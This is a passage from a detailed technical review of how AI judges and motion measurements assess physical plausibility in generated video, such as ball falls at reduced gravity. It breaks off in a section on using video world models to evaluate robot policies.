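Choosing viewers who are better at noticing errors may help more than adding viewers. Some people in the virtual-reality experiment regularly rejected the slow ball. Researchers building a dataset could give more weight to ratings from such people. To identify them, researchers would need to test viewers on clips with known errors, because agreement with other viewers doesn't show who notices the errors.

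Averaging people's judgments doesn't correct a wrong expectation they share. The 30 students in Padova thought a polystyrene ball looked most natural when it fell at about 60% of Earth's gravity. Adding a thousand students with the same expectation would only make the estimate of that preference more precise. On clips like these, viewers would object more often to the correct fall than to the slow one, and so would an AI judge that perfectly matched their average opinion.

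## Judges trained or structured to find physical violations

Researchers have tried to improve judges by training them on faulty clips, asking them narrower questions and giving them tools that measure what is in a video. Any of these can raise the hit rate, but so can making a judge more likely to flag any clip, real or not. *PhyDetEx* (Wang, Wang and Zhang, 2025) told five open models that the clips they were judging were AI-generated. One of them, InternVL2.5 26B, then flagged 90% of physically impossible clips instead of 65%, but it also flagged 48% of real clips instead of 22%, so its Youden's J barely changed, from 0.43 to 0.42. In the other four models, J rose by only 0.03 to 0.08. A method's higher hit rate is evidence of better physics judgement only if the method raises J by more than this prompt did.

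### Following objects from frame to frame

Many video models cut each frame into small patches and encode every frame separately. They keep no record of which patches show the same object at different moments, so they can easily miss a ball that jumps or changes shape. Motamed, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TRAVL*, added this record using CoTracker, a program that follows the centre of each patch through the clip. Its output controls a new attention layer, in which the network updates its description of each patch using other patches. The new description of patch $i$ is

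$$\mathbf{y}_i=\sum_{j:\,M_{ij}=1} w_{ij}\,\mathbf{v}_j$$

Here $\mathbf{v}_j$ is the information that patch $j$ contributes, and $w_{ij}$ is its weight, which is larger when the network finds a closer match between the two patches. $M_{ij}$ is 1 only if the tracker placed both patches on the same path, so a patch that shows the ball receives information only from patches that showed it at other times. A second new layer compares patches within a single frame.

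The training set had 3,482 clips and 19,708 questions with answers. The plausible clips were real and the implausible ones were generated. Motamed and colleagues asked the same kinds of question about both, so that the wording would not reveal the answer.

Motamed and colleagues also built a test, ImplausiBench, with 150 real clips and 150 implausible ones generated from the same first frames. Its multiple-choice questions are designed to avoid a flaw in an earlier benchmark, *Impossible Videos*, whose answer options contained hints. GPT-4o had answered 51% of that benchmark's physics questions correctly without seeing any video, compared with 20% for guessing. The team rewrote its own options until such hints gave little help. Without video, GPT-4o then got about 22% right, compared with 14% for guessing.

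The table shows how versions of one open model, LLaVA-NeXT, did when they only had to call each clip plausible or implausible.

| Version of LLaVA-NeXT | Implausible clips judged correctly | Real clips judged correctly | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 10.0% | 98.7% | 0.09 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data | 83.3% | 45.3% | 0.29 |
| Tracked paths only | 82.7% | 52.0% | 0.35 |
| Comparison within frames only | 84.7% | 53.3% | 0.38 |
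| TRAVL (both new layers) | 84.0% | 57.3% | 0.41 |

TRAVL caught far more faults than the untrained model, but it also wrongly flagged 43% of the real clips. Much of the gain in J could come from a lower threshold for flagging clips. If the oddness a judge detects follows bell curves of equal width for real and faulty clips, the best J each model could reach by changing only its threshold is about 0.36 for the untrained model, 0.33 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.44 with TRAVL. These estimates are rough because the untrained model flagged only two real clips, but they suggest that ordinary fine-tuning made the model flag more clips without making it much better at telling faulty clips from real ones.

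The tracked paths may not be the main reason for TRAVL's advantage either. The version that only compared patches within frames had a J within 0.03 of the full version's. With 150 clips of each kind, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

Motamed and colleagues also had people check whether each model's written description of the clip was correct. This is a better test of physics, because a judge that only recognises the look of generated video cannot describe what went wrong. On implausible clips, the share of correct descriptions rose from 3% for the untrained model to 34% with ordinary fine-tuning and 53% with TRAVL. On real clips, it fell from 99% to 45% with fine-tuning and 47% with TRAVL. TRAVL's average across both was 50%, slightly below the untrained model's 51%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with no special training, described 41% of implausible clips and 100% of real clips correctly.

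### Learning from matched pairs

Wang and colleagues trained their judge on pairs of clips instead. They had a language model rewrite captions of real videos so that one event in each became physically impossible and everything else stayed the same. The generator HunyuanVideo then made a clip from each new caption. A large multimodal model, told that the clips were generated, discarded those that did not show the intended violation. The researchers used the remaining 2,588 pairs to fine-tune Qwen2.5-VL 7B into PhyDetEx, which gives a verdict and an explanation.

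The pairs seem to matter a great deal. When Wang and colleagues replaced some of them with unrelated clips, the trained model caught only 2.4% of violations in *Impossible Videos*. Its F1 score was still 71.3, higher than the untrained model's 70.3. The researchers evidently calculated F1 for finding plausible clips, so a judge that approves every clip scores well.

For PhyDetEx's own test, people picked out 250 generated clips with violations and 250 clips without. The untrained model judged 57.2% of the implausible clips and 86.4% of the plausible ones correctly. PhyDetEx judged 75.6% and 89.2% correctly, which raised J from 0.44 to 0.65. Unlike TRAVL, it caught more violations without raising more false alarms.

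The method is limited, though, because a violation entered the training set only if another judge could already detect it. A clip whose only error was an object falling at 80% of Earth's gravity would probably have been filtered out.

### Physics, or the look of a generator?

TRAVL's plausible-or-implausible test cannot show whether the judge learned physics, because the judge could do well by telling real video from generated video. As in *Physion-Eval*, every plausible clip was real and every implausible one was generated, and the training clips had the same pattern. Three of the six generators listed for the test (Pika, Runway and Kling) had also supplied training clips. Motamed and colleagues give one combined score for all six, so it is unclear whether the gain extends to generators that supplied no training clips.

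PhyDetEx was tested much better, because the fakes it was trained on came from HunyuanVideo, while the faulty test clips came from Wan 2.1 and CogVideoX. Of the 250 plausible test clips, 102 were also generated, so a judge that flagged every generated clip would have judged at most 148 of the plausible clips (59%) correctly.

PhyDetEx wrongly flagged only 27 plausible clips. Even if all 27 were generated, it flagged 26% of the sound generated clips and 76% of the faulty ones, so its J among generated clips alone was at least

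$$J \ge 0.756-\frac{27}{102}\approx 0.49$$

The same calculation for the untrained model gives a J of at least 0.24. How much training helped among generated clips depends on how the false alarms were divided between real and generated clips. If that division was the same before and after training, J rose by roughly 0.2.

A judge could still score well by flagging video that looks low-quality, because 195 of the faulty clips came from the smallest version of Wan 2.1, while the researchers describe the plausible generated clips as high-quality. However, when Wang and colleagues later used PhyDetEx to rank generators on 50 prompts, it approved 66% of the clips from that small model. It also approved 60% of the clips from HunyuanVideo, which had appeared in its training data only in faulty examples. So neither generator's look was enough to make PhyDetEx flag a clip.

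PhyDetEx probably also learned something about the look of generated video. On *Impossible Videos*, where all the plausible clips are real, J rose from 0.35 to 0.74, a gain nearly twice as large as on the mixed test. But the benchmark's faulty clips, like the training clips, came from captions that described impossible events, so similar content could also explain the larger gain. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need faulty and sound clips from the same new generator, matched for visual quality. PhyJudge-9B's developers tested it on one unseen generator but did not make this comparison either.

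Both trained judges are also small models built on older systems. Without such training, Claude Opus 5.5 reached a J of about 0.86 on clips of people walking into walls, so the gains from training may not carry over to stronger judges.

### Asking about objects, then actions, then physics

A judge can also improve without training if it gets better questions. *Physics Question Scene Graph* (Pothiraj, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses a multimodal model to turn the prompt for a clip into yes/no questions about whether the right objects are present, whether the right actions happen, and whether the results look physically correct. Arrows between the questions show which ones depend on others. If the answer to a question is no, the program marks all the questions that depend on it as no without asking them.

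One of their examples is a prompt for a dispenser that pours water into a glass of orange juice. The model's instructions include 20 questions for it:

1. Five questions cover objects, including the dispenser, its spout and the juice in the glass.
2. Seven cover actions. The judge checks whether water leaves the spout, whether it lands in the glass and whether the level in the glass rises.
3. Eight cover physics. The judge checks, for instance, whether drops splash up from the juice, whether the mixture gets paler and whether the glass gains about as much liquid as the dispenser loses.

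The overall score is the share of yes answers. If no water left the spout, the judge would skip the questions about splashing and mixing and mark them no. This avoids asking about events that never happened, but it also lowers a clip's physics score even if the clip breaks no physical law.

In one generated clip of this scene, water flows from the dispenser although the water inside is below the spout. The closest question is whether fluid flows out if the level is above the spout. The clip doesn't show that situation, so a judge could reasonably answer yes. Even if the judge answered no, and yes to everything else, the clip would score 19 out of 20. The question about volume would apply to a glass that ends up with 15% too much water, but it doesn't help the judge measure the water.

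Pothiraj and colleagues compared the scores with people's overall ratings of 195 clips from Sora 2, Veo 3 and Wan 2.1. The correlation was 0.38 when Gemini 2.5 Pro rated each clip directly and 0.47 with the question graph, so the share of variation in people's ratings that the scores accounted for rose from about 15% to 22%. Some of this agreement could come from telling the generators apart, since Wan 2.1 scored well below the other two.

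The models wrote questions that closely matched people's for the same prompts, but their answers were the main weakness. When the researchers checked answers against people's on 30 clips, the best model, GPT-5.5, was right about objects 88% of the time and about physics only 65% of the time. The models tended to answer yes. In one clip, smoke shot out sideways from burning paper, and the judge described it as rising with a slight drift.

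When people answered the questions instead, the correlation with overall ratings reached 0.80. Pothiraj and colleagues take this as a sign of how well the method could work with better models. But the correlation could also be high because people overlook the same errors when answering questions as when rating clips. Their answers to the physics questions had a correlation of only 0.57 with physics ratings. One reason is that the questions cover only what the prompt implies, so none would cover a chair in the background sinking into the floor.

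The method does not train the judge on fakes, so the judge cannot learn the look of particular generators. On 100 clips from *VideoPhy-2*, its scores also correlated better with people's physics ratings than those of the benchmark's own trained judge (0.50 compared with 0.42).

### Stating the expected outcome first

*PhyMetric* (Meng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) also uses specific questions, but first tells the judge what should happen. For each of 1,115 scenes, a language model that has not seen the video briefly describes the physical law, the expected sequence of events and likely mistakes. The judge then answers eight yes/no questions, each accompanied by frames from the relevant moment.

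In one scene, an apple should fall from a branch and keep speeding up until it lands, according to the description. The judge looked at three frames of a generated clip, found the apple hovering just below the branch, and answered no when asked whether it sped up. Three frames were enough to reveal this gross error, but they might not reveal a fall at 60% of Earth's gravity.

Meng and colleagues report that specific questions are essential. When they replaced the eight specific questions with one general question about whether the physics was correct, the accuracy of their main judge, Qwen3.5-9B, fell from about 73% to 48%. This comparison shows very little, because the "correct" answers describe an ideal clip, and in every scene four are yes and four are no. A judge that gives the same answer to the general question all eight times therefore scores exactly 50%, even if its answer is right.

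For the same reason, the accuracy figures do not measure how good a judge is. If a clip is faulty, a perfect judge will often disagree with answers that describe an ideal clip. A judge that ignored the video and answered from the description could score close to 100%.

The comparison with people is more useful. Fifty annotators answered the same questions for 100 scenes, without seeing the descriptions of what should happen. The table shows how closely the judges' scores for each scene correlated with the annotators'.

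| Judge | General question, no description | Specific questions, no description | Specific questions with description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

All of these correlations are weak. With 100 scenes, each has a standard error of about 0.1, so the differences could easily be chance. For Qwen3.5-9B, the specific questions did no better than the general one. A third judge, Qwen2.5-VL, scored 0.10 with the description, but its score without the description is 0.215 in one of the paper's tables and 0.015 in another, so it is unclear whether the description helped or hurt. The highest correlation was 0.29, for GPT-5.4 using descriptions written by a different model.

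### Adding tools and a record of the evidence

If a judge has trouble seeing what happened in a video, other programs can help detect it. *VeriPhy* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a prompt into checkable claims and plans how to test them before it processes any frames. Depending on the claim, it can call programs that track objects, count them, estimate which is in front, read text or detect sounds. A multimodal model checks the claims that no tool can test.

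Each check ends in "supported", "contradicted" or "unknown". The system calls a clip implausible if any claim is contradicted and plausible if every claim is supported. Otherwise it abstains. For example, one prompt required a dolphin to dive out of sight. A tracker found that the dolphin had moved upwards by about twice its radius, and another check found it in all 121 frames. Both results contradicted the prompt.

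Xu and colleagues tested VeriPhy on 149 generated clips in which a person had recorded 304 flaws, and it found 228 of them. The same multimodal model found 222 when given just the prompt and the frames and asked to list what was wrong. A version that asked one yes/no question per claim found only 164, so splitting a question into parts can also make a judge worse.

The physical measurement tools seem to have contributed little to the total of 228 flaws. The system called them for 227 checks. They abstained on 166, often because they could not find the right object, and reported a contradiction on the other 61. They never confirmed that a motion was correct, so we can't tell from these results how often they would wrongly reject a correct one. A stronger closed model, which re-examined claims that the first model had passed, accounted for 83 of the flaws. Without it, the total could have fallen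 as low as 145.

Only seven of the 304 flaws in the test concerned physical motion, and VeriPhy found four of them. The largest group, 137 flaws, concerned whether a requested action happened. Every clip contained a flaw, so the test cannot measure VeriPhy's false-alarm rate or J. VeriPhy reported 871 flaws, of which 26% matched a recorded flaw. The rest could be false alarms or real flaws that the one annotator missed. Xu and colleagues had also used these clips to develop the system.

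VeriPhy claims an advantage over plain prompting because every verdict comes with a record of the claim, the frames, the measurement and the rule applied. It does not claim to find many more flaws. A person can use the record to check the verdict. In one case, the system misread the aspect ratio "9:16" in a prompt as a pair of durations and reported that the clip had the wrong length. The mistake is obvious from the record but would be hard to spot in a bare verdict of "implausible". In another case, a tool looking for seagulls found only fighter jets, and the record showed that it had abstained for that reason.

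There is not yet good evidence of how well VeriPhy works on new generators. Xu and colleagues ran it on 601 clips from *Physion-Eval*, which they had not used in development. But the public version of that dataset has no real clips, and nobody has verified that the clips that appear fault-free really are, so VeriPhy's false-alarm rate is still unknown.

They also tried using VeriPhy's verdicts to improve video. When VeriPhy found a fault in a clip from the generator Cosmos3-Nano, a program rewrote the prompt to address it, and Cosmos3-Nano generated a new clip. Of 65 clips that VeriPhy had called implausible, it called 49 plausible after the rewrite. Across all 589 clips in the experiment, the average physics score from *VideoPhy-2*'s trained judge went from 3.59 to 3.58 out of 5. Since the system rewrote prompts for only 87 of those clips, even a real improvement would have moved the average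 only slightly. The trained judge also agrees only weakly with people about individual clips. The new clips may have been better, but the only evidence comes from VeriPhy, the same system whose verdicts prompted the rewrites.

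## Measuring motion in place of judging it by eye

VeriPhy's measuring tools often could not find the right object. Measuring is much easier when a clip shows one ball and the camera stays still. A program can then follow the ball, calculate its acceleration and compare it with physical law, without anyone deciding whether the fall looks right. This also gives the size of the error, so it can reveal errors that viewers miss.

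### Fitting a fall

Suppose a generated clip shows someone dropping a basketball, and a tracking program marks the ball's centre in every frame. A basketball is 24 cm across and this one is 60 pixels across, so each pixel represents 0.4 cm. The clip plays at 24 frames per second, so four frames last 0.167 seconds. The table gives invented positions for every fourth frame after release.

| Frame | Time (s) | Distance fallen (pixels) | Distance fallen (cm) | Best fit (cm) | Left over (cm) |
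|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.167 | 15 | 6.0 | 5.6 | +0.4 |
| 8 | 0.333 | 54 | 21.6 | 22.2 | −0.6 |
| 12 | 0.500 | 126 | 50.4 | 50.0 | +0.4 |
| 16 | 0.667 | 222 | 88.8 | 88.9 | −0.1 |

An object that falls from rest covers a distance of $h=\tfrac{1}{2}gt^2$. The best fit is the value of $g$ that makes the squared differences between the measured and predicted distances as small as possible. With distances in metres, it is

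$$g_{\text{eff}}=\frac{2\sum h_i t_i^2}{\sum t_i^4}=\frac{2\times 0.546}{0.273}\approx 4.0\ \text{m/s}^2$$

or 41% of Earth's gravity. The differences left over, called residuals, are all smaller than two pixels and follow no pattern. The ball therefore accelerated steadily, but far too slowly.

The residuals matter because the formula gives an acceleration for any motion. If the ball had covered the same 88.8 cm at constant speed, the formula would give 4.5 m/s², which is closer to Earth's gravity even though the ball never speeds up. The residuals would show the poor fit, because the ball would be 19 cm ahead of the fitted curve at frame 8 and about 12 cm behind it at frame 16.

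A ball may also already be moving when the measurements start. *Does a Higher Frame Rate Improve the Measurement of g?* (2026) measured ten real two-metre drops and allowed for this by fitting $x(t)=A+Bt+Ct^2$, where $A$ is the starting position, $B$ is the starting speed, and $2C$ is the acceleration due to gravity.

*GAUGE* (2026) fitted a curve to the first fall of a bouncing ball in generated videos and found that recent generators get both the shape of the curve and the value of gravity wrong. Seedance 2.0 came closest to Earth's gravity of 9.8 m/s², but its value was only 1.84 m/s² and its ball did not accelerate steadily. Another generator's ball fitted the expected curve better, but its acceleration was only 0.088 m/s². Genie 3's ball had a slightly negative acceleration.

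*From Prompts to Physical Laws* (2026) reports much better results from detailed prompts. Three AI-generated scenes, including a skydiver slowed by air resistance, matched physical formulas with an $R^2$ above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. But a high $R^2$ mainly shows that the curve has the right shape, and a ball falling at a hundredth of Earth's gravity can produce the same shape. The fitted values were also within published ranges, although the range for a skydiver's drag coefficient was wide, about 1.5 to 3.5.

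### Unknown scale and unknown speed

The tracker measures a fall of $y$ pixels in $n$ frames. If each pixel represents $m$ metres and the scene really runs at $f$ frames per second, then

$$g_{\text{eff}}=\frac{2\,m f^2 y}{n^2}$$

The image does not directly supply $m$ or $f$. If the ball in the example were an exercise ball 59 cm across, $m$ would be 2.45 times larger and the effective gravity would be 9.8 m/s². The result would also be 9.8 m/s² if the ball were a basketball and the clip played at 64% of normal speed. *WorldBench* (2026) places a ruler in its free-fall scenes to give generators the scale, but a ruler does not show whether a clip is in slow motion.

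The two-ball rule used in *Principia* avoids the problem, because dividing one ball's equation by the other's cancels the scale, frame rate and gravity that they share:

$$\frac{h_1}{h_2}=\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}g t_1^2}{\tfrac{1}{2}g t_2^2}=\frac{t_1^2}{t_2^2}$$

Suppose the lower ball falls 200 pixels and the upper one falls 450. The ratio of the heights is 0.44, or two-thirds squared, so if the lower ball lands after 14 frames, the upper one should land after 21. If it takes 26 frames instead, the ratio of the squared times is 0.29, not 0.44. Playing the clip at half speed changes the times to 28 and 52 frames but leaves the ratio at 0.29. No choice of scale, playback speed or gravity can make this clip correct.

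The balls must start falling at the same moment and stay at the same distance from the camera. *PhysQ2QBench* (2026), which uses three balls, states both conditions in its prompt. If both balls hover for six frames before dropping, the correct times of 14 and 21 frames become 20 and 27, and the ratio rises to 0.55 even though both balls accelerate correctly.

### Effective gravity in six generators

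In a 2025 study, Thozhiyoor and colleagues measured how balls fall in generated video, using single drops and pairs. They created 75 scenes in the 3D program Blender with a sports ball between 0.5 and 4 metres above the ground, so they knew every height. They gave each generator the first frame and a text prompt, and it made four versions of the fall. A tracker found the moment of landing, and the researchers calculated effective gravity as $2h/t^2$, where $h$ is the drop height and $t$ is the fall time.

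The table shows the results before and after correcting for playback speed. The last column, for two-ball clips, gives the average number of extra frames the upper ball needed to fall as far as the lower ball did.

| Generator | Mean gravity (m/s²) | Median | Mean after speed correction | Median after speed correction | Upper ball's delay (frames) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 2B | 1.85 | 1.30 | 10.34 | 7.24 | −2.8 |
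| Cosmos 14B | 1.51 | 1.01 | 10.86 | 7.19 | 4.0 |
| Hunyuan | 1.97 | 1.15 | 13.85 | 7.06 | |
| Veo 3 | 2.27 | 2.08 | 9.39 | 8.50 | 6.7 |
| Wan 5B | 1.81 | 1.24 | 10.24 | 7.22 | −4.2 |
| Wan 14B | 2.18 | 1.19 | 13.78 | 7.78 | 2.2 |
| Wan 5B with adapter | 6.43 | 6.38 | 10.27 | 9.74 | −1.0 |
| Wan 14B with adapter | 5.51 | 5.63 | 10.00 | 10.10 | 0.1 |

In videos from the six unmodified generators, average gravitational acceleration ranged from 15% to 23% of Earth's. The paper's introduction gives a lower minimum, 0.38 m/s², but that figure matches only a separate test in which the researchers steered the ball along a set path.

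Two features of the method could bias these values in opposite directions. The formula counts any time the ball spends hovering as part of the fall, so a ball that hovers for a quarter of a second and then falls one metre correctly would get 4.1 m/s². Hovering can't explain the whole shortfall, because the ball's successive positions are also too close together during the fall. Most clips also lasted only about two seconds, and a ball dropped from four metres has to accelerate at 2 m/s² or more to land in that time. If slower falls were left out because the ball never landed, the true averages are even lower.

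Adding the height, the ball's diameter and the correct acceleration to the prompt did not help. Wan 5B's average rose slightly to 2.06 m/s², while Veo 3's fell to 1.63.

Thozhiyoor and colleagues also conclude that larger models do worse. That holds for the two Cosmos models, but the evidence from the Wan models is weak because the larger one had a higher mean but almost the same median.

### Whether a faster playback speed repairs the falls

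If the generators only made everything in slow motion, one speed correction per generator would fix all its clips. Thozhiyoor and colleagues estimated that correction from 30 scenes and applied it to the other 45. The clips needed to play 2.1 to 2.8 times faster. This brought most of the average accelerations close to 9.81 m/s², but individual clips still varied widely. For Veo 3, the middle half of the values ran from 4.2 to 13.7 m/s².

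They then calculated a separate correction for each scene from two of its four versions and tested it on the other two. They report no substantial improvement, but for Veo 3 the middle half of the values narrowed to between 8.6 and 11.1 m/s². Veo 3 therefore seems to make much the same timing error each time it generates a given scene, but a different error in other scenes. An engineer could use this correction to repair a new clip only if they already knew how long the fall should take.

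The two-ball test, on 50 scenes with identical balls, rules out slow motion as the full explanation. Veo 3's upper ball took 6.7 frames (more than a quarter of a second) longer than the lower one to cover the same distance, while Wan 5B's took 4.2 frames less. Individual clips were much further off, with Veo 3's delays ranging from −42 to 28 frames. A hover shared by both balls would cancel out of this measure, so it cannot explain the delays.

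### A small adapter

Thozhiyoor and colleagues partly corrected the Wan models with an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained while the original model stays unchanged. They trained the Wan 5B adapter on 100 clips of single falling balls, which took about six hours on two graphics processors. Average gravity rose from 1.81 to 6.43 m/s², though individual clips still ranged from 1.24 to 16.64.

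The adapter also improved two-ball drops, which were not in its training data. For Wan 5B, the delays ranged from −35 to 30 frames without the adapter and from −8 to 4 with it. The gain was smaller on 361 real scenes of falling objects, where the average distance between the generated and real paths shrank by 14%.

### Which of these errors viewers would see

A one-metre drop takes 0.45 seconds under Earth's gravity, but 0.94 to 1.15 seconds at the unmodified generators' average gravities. That adds 12 to 17 frames, compared with three at 60% of Earth's gravity, which people accept for a light ball. Most viewers should notice the average error if familiar objects show the scale of the scene. They could still miss it against a plain background, since many of the students tested by Vicovaro and colleagues accepted a bouncing disc at a sixteenth of Earth's gravity.

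With the adapter, falls in Wan 5B's videos average 66% of Earth's gravity, and a one-metre drop lands only two or three frames late. Viewers who accept falls at 60% would probably accept these too. The adapter makes the error much smaller but also much harder to see, so a checker might approve falls whose gravity is still a third too low.

None of these studies tested whether viewers notice a delay between two balls. Some failures are obvious, as in a Veo 3 clip where the upper ball has barely moved when the lower one lands. But a delay of one frame, about the average for Wan 5B with the adapter, would be very hard to see.

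### Comparing a clip with real footage

Fitting a law works only for events simple enough to have a known equation. Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2026) covered a wider range in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* by filming real events. Their benchmark, Physics-IQ, has 66 scenarios, such as a row of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle. They filmed each scenario twice from three angles. A generator receives the opening of a clip, or only the last frame before the event, and has to produce the next five seconds.

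A program then marks the pixels that change in the real and generated clips and divides the area they share by their combined area. If the ball's path covers 1,000 pixels in each clip and 600 of them overlap, the result is 600/1,400, or 0.43. Other scores cover when the motion happens, how much there is and how closely the pixels match. Because a real event never repeats exactly, the match between the two real takes counts as 100%. The best of the eight early model versions tested reached 29.5%.

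The researchers also asked five PhD students in computer science which of two clips looked more physically plausible. The clips came from 25 scenarios, and the researchers blurred them so that differences in sharpness would not affect the answers. Each student saw 40 pairs of a real and a generated clip, and 20 pairs in which each clip came from a different generator. Their choices broadly agreed with the Physics-IQ ranking, especially when the generators differed greatly in quality.

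This is modest support because each model was compared with real footage only about 25 times, and students could have picked the real clip without thinking about physics. The blur may also have hidden small physical errors.

A later audit, *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026), found that some of the scores depended on things other than physics. Of the 198 test clips it examined, 69 had unclear prompts and 59 contained movement unrelated to the event. One prompt did not say how fast a tennis ball was rolling towards a rubber duck, and a generated ball stopped before reaching it. After the researchers corrected the prompts, footage and scoring, the ranking of six newer generators changed, with four of the 15 possible pairs switching order.

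### Testing a law without a reference clip

A clip can differ from the real footage and still be physically correct. Tragoudaras, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Newtonian Mechanics in Video Generative Models with Real Physical Systems*, showed this by comparing real recordings of the same kind of event that began under slightly different conditions. For thrown balls, the overlap in place and time was only 0.010, where 1 is a perfect match. This test is harsher than the one in Physics-IQ, which compares two takes under the same conditions. But a single frame doesn't show the starting speed, so clips generated from one can also differ from the real footage in their starting conditions.

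Their own test, Morpheus, tracks an object, fits the appropriate equation of motion and checks whether certain quantities stay constant. For a falling ball of mass $m$, one of these is energy per kilogram:

$$\frac{E}{m}=\frac{1}{2}v^2+gy$$

As the height $y$ decreases, the speed $v$ must increase just enough to keep the total the same. Real recordings scored at least 0.96 out of 1 for the equation and 0.90 for the constant quantities. The best generator, which was given both the first and last frames of the event, had a combined score of 0.66. *VideoPhy-2*'s trained judge was much less reliable on the same real recordings and passed only 23.6% of them.

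Morpheus can miss the gravity error that Thozhiyoor and colleagues found. Its equation score stayed close to 1 when the researchers shrank the real paths to half their size. Halving every distance changes the data in the same way as halving gravity, so a ball that accelerates steadily at half of Earth's gravity should also score close to 1.

### Estimating the true frame rate

To address the unknown playback speed, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Pulse of Motion*, trained a neural network called Visual Chronometer to estimate a clip's true frame rate from its motion alone. They trained it on clips with verified frame rates, and its average error on 4,000 real clips was 9%.

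For all 16 generators tested, the estimated frame rate was higher on average than the rate in the video file, so the clips play too slowly. Veo 3.1 Fast's clips play at 24 frames per second but seem to need about 36, and Wan 2.2 5B's seem to need about 33. Speeding up Wan's clips to that rate would multiply the measured gravity by $(32.8/24)^2$, or 1.87, which would raise the 1.81 m/s² measured for falling balls to only 3.4 m/s². This is a rough comparison because the scenes differed, but it suggests that falls are slow even compared with other motion in Wan's clips.

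People notice the general slowness when they can compare clips. Their preferences in 1,490 comparisons imply that they would choose a clip replayed at its estimated rate over the original about 70% of the time.

Multimodal models were bad at estimating frame rates, and one estimated 30 frames per second for every clip. However, their reported errors are consistent with a test in which every clip ran at 50 frames per second, while the clips used for Visual Chronometer averaged 39. Their errors therefore can't be compared directly with Visual Chronometer's.

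### Surprise as a measure

Some researchers use a predictive model's error as a sign of bad physics. V-JEPA 2, for instance, turns the early frames of a clip into a compressed description, predicts the description of later frames and compares that prediction with the description of the actual frames. The difference is the clip's "surprise". *Improving the Physics of Video Generation with VJEPA-2 Reward Signal* (2025) describes generating 16 versions of a clip and keeping the one with the lowest surprise.

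Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, tested a model's surprise score on animations of a sphere that fell towards either a solid platform or an opening, then stopped or carried on. The score was higher when the sphere stopped in both settings, although stopping is correct on a platform and impossible above an opening. With a fixed cut-off, the score wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible events as impossible, and its Youden's J was 0.08, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

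Averaging surprise over a whole clip can also hide a physical violation. In an example from *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026), the impossible clip was more surprising than the matching possible clip where the violation occurred, but less surprising overall.

### Where measurement fails

Small tracking errors can greatly change the acceleration measured for a short fall. In a physically correct one-metre drop filmed at 24 frames per second, marking the landing one frame late gives an acceleration of 8.2 m/s² instead of 9.8, and marking it one frame early gives 11.9. Thozhiyoor and colleagues checked results above 50 m/s² by hand, but that check would not catch a tracking error that made a ball seem to fall too slowly.

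The worst violations may leave no motion to measure, as when a ball vanishes in mid-air. Morpheus discards clips in which objects vanish, multiply or barely move, which removed 16% of clips for the best generator and more than 45% for some others. *Foresight at the Event Boundary* (2026) likewise measures falls only when the release and impact can be identified. Averaging only the remaining clips would overrate a generator that often makes objects disappear, unless the discarded clips also count against it, as they do in part of Morpheus's score.

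Camera movement adds false motion or hides real motion. If the camera in the basketball example tilted down to follow the ball and cancelled 100 of the 222 pixels it fell, the effective gravity calculated from the last position would drop from 4.0 to 2.2 m/s². Asking for a fixed camera does not always prevent camera movement. Rädsch and colleagues show a clip that zooms in on a teapot even though the prompt asked for no camera movement. Tracking the background can correct for a moving camera, but only if the generator keeps the background rigid.

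Liquids rarely have a single point to track. To test viscosity, *WorldBench* instead measures the steady speed of a sinking object, but this does not test the liquid's volume or splashes. Physics-IQ includes liquids, but it compares generated video with real footage, so a splash that lands in a different place scores lower even if it is just as plausible.

Even when a program tracks an object's path perfectly, checking the motion requires the right equation. A balloon that accelerates downward at 2 m/s² may be moving correctly, but a steel ball falling that way in an ordinary room is not. The path alone doesn't distinguish these cases, so a person or a model still has to recognise the object and the forces acting on it.

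## What this means for overseeing video world models

Robotics laboratories already use generated video to compare robot policies, and some train policies inside it. If nobody notices a physical error in the video, a laboratory can pick the wrong policy or teach a robot movements that fail in reality. The harm depends on the task as well as the size of the error.

### How closely simulated success matches real success

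In a test inside a world model, the robot's policy receives a frame and chooses a movement, the world model generates the next few frames from that movement, and the cycle repeats. Afterwards, a person or an AI judge decides whether the robot completed its task. Researchers can then compare the policy's success rate in generated video with its success rate on a real robot.

Google DeepMind used a video world model to evaluate eight versions of a policy that controls a two-armed robot, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction. People scored the eight-second clips. According to *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, the simulator ranked the policies accurately but predicted lower success rates than the real robots achieved. It also predicted which changes to a scene would lower one policy's success rate most. Extra objects on the table lowered it least, a new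 background lowered it more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up lowered it most. Across these changes, predicted and real success had a correlation of 0.86.

Other groups report even closer agreement. Jeon and Ye found a correlation of 0.989 between success in their simulator and a leaderboard of real-robot results for eight policies. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.983 for six policies, but its test was easier in one respect because the world model received each policy's sequence of actions, so the policies never had to react to generated frames. *PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 policies, with 20 real and 50 simulated runs each, and found a correlation of 0.88.

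Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) got much lower figures in *WorldFailBench*. They ran five policies on 20 two-armed tasks in seven world models and compared the results with those from a conventional physics simulator. The best world model had an average correlation of 0.597 with the simulator, and two had negative averages. Repeated runs in the simulator had a correlation of 0.942 with the original runs, so random variation explains little of the gap.

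One reason for such different figures is that a correlation depends on how much the policies differ, as *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* hints when it says that agreement depends on the policies tested. Suppose simulated success equals real success plus a random error with standard deviation $s_e$, and that real success varies between policies with standard deviation $s_r$. The expected correlation is then roughly

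$$r=\frac{s_r}{\sqrt{s_r^2+s_e^2}}$$

With an error of 10 percentage points, $r$ is 0.95 if the policies' success rates have a standard deviation of 30 points, but only 0.45 if the standard deviation is 5 points. A simulator can therefore separate good policies from bad ones very well and still be of little use for choosing between two similar versions of the same policy, which developers often need to do.

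### Failed grasps that turn into successes

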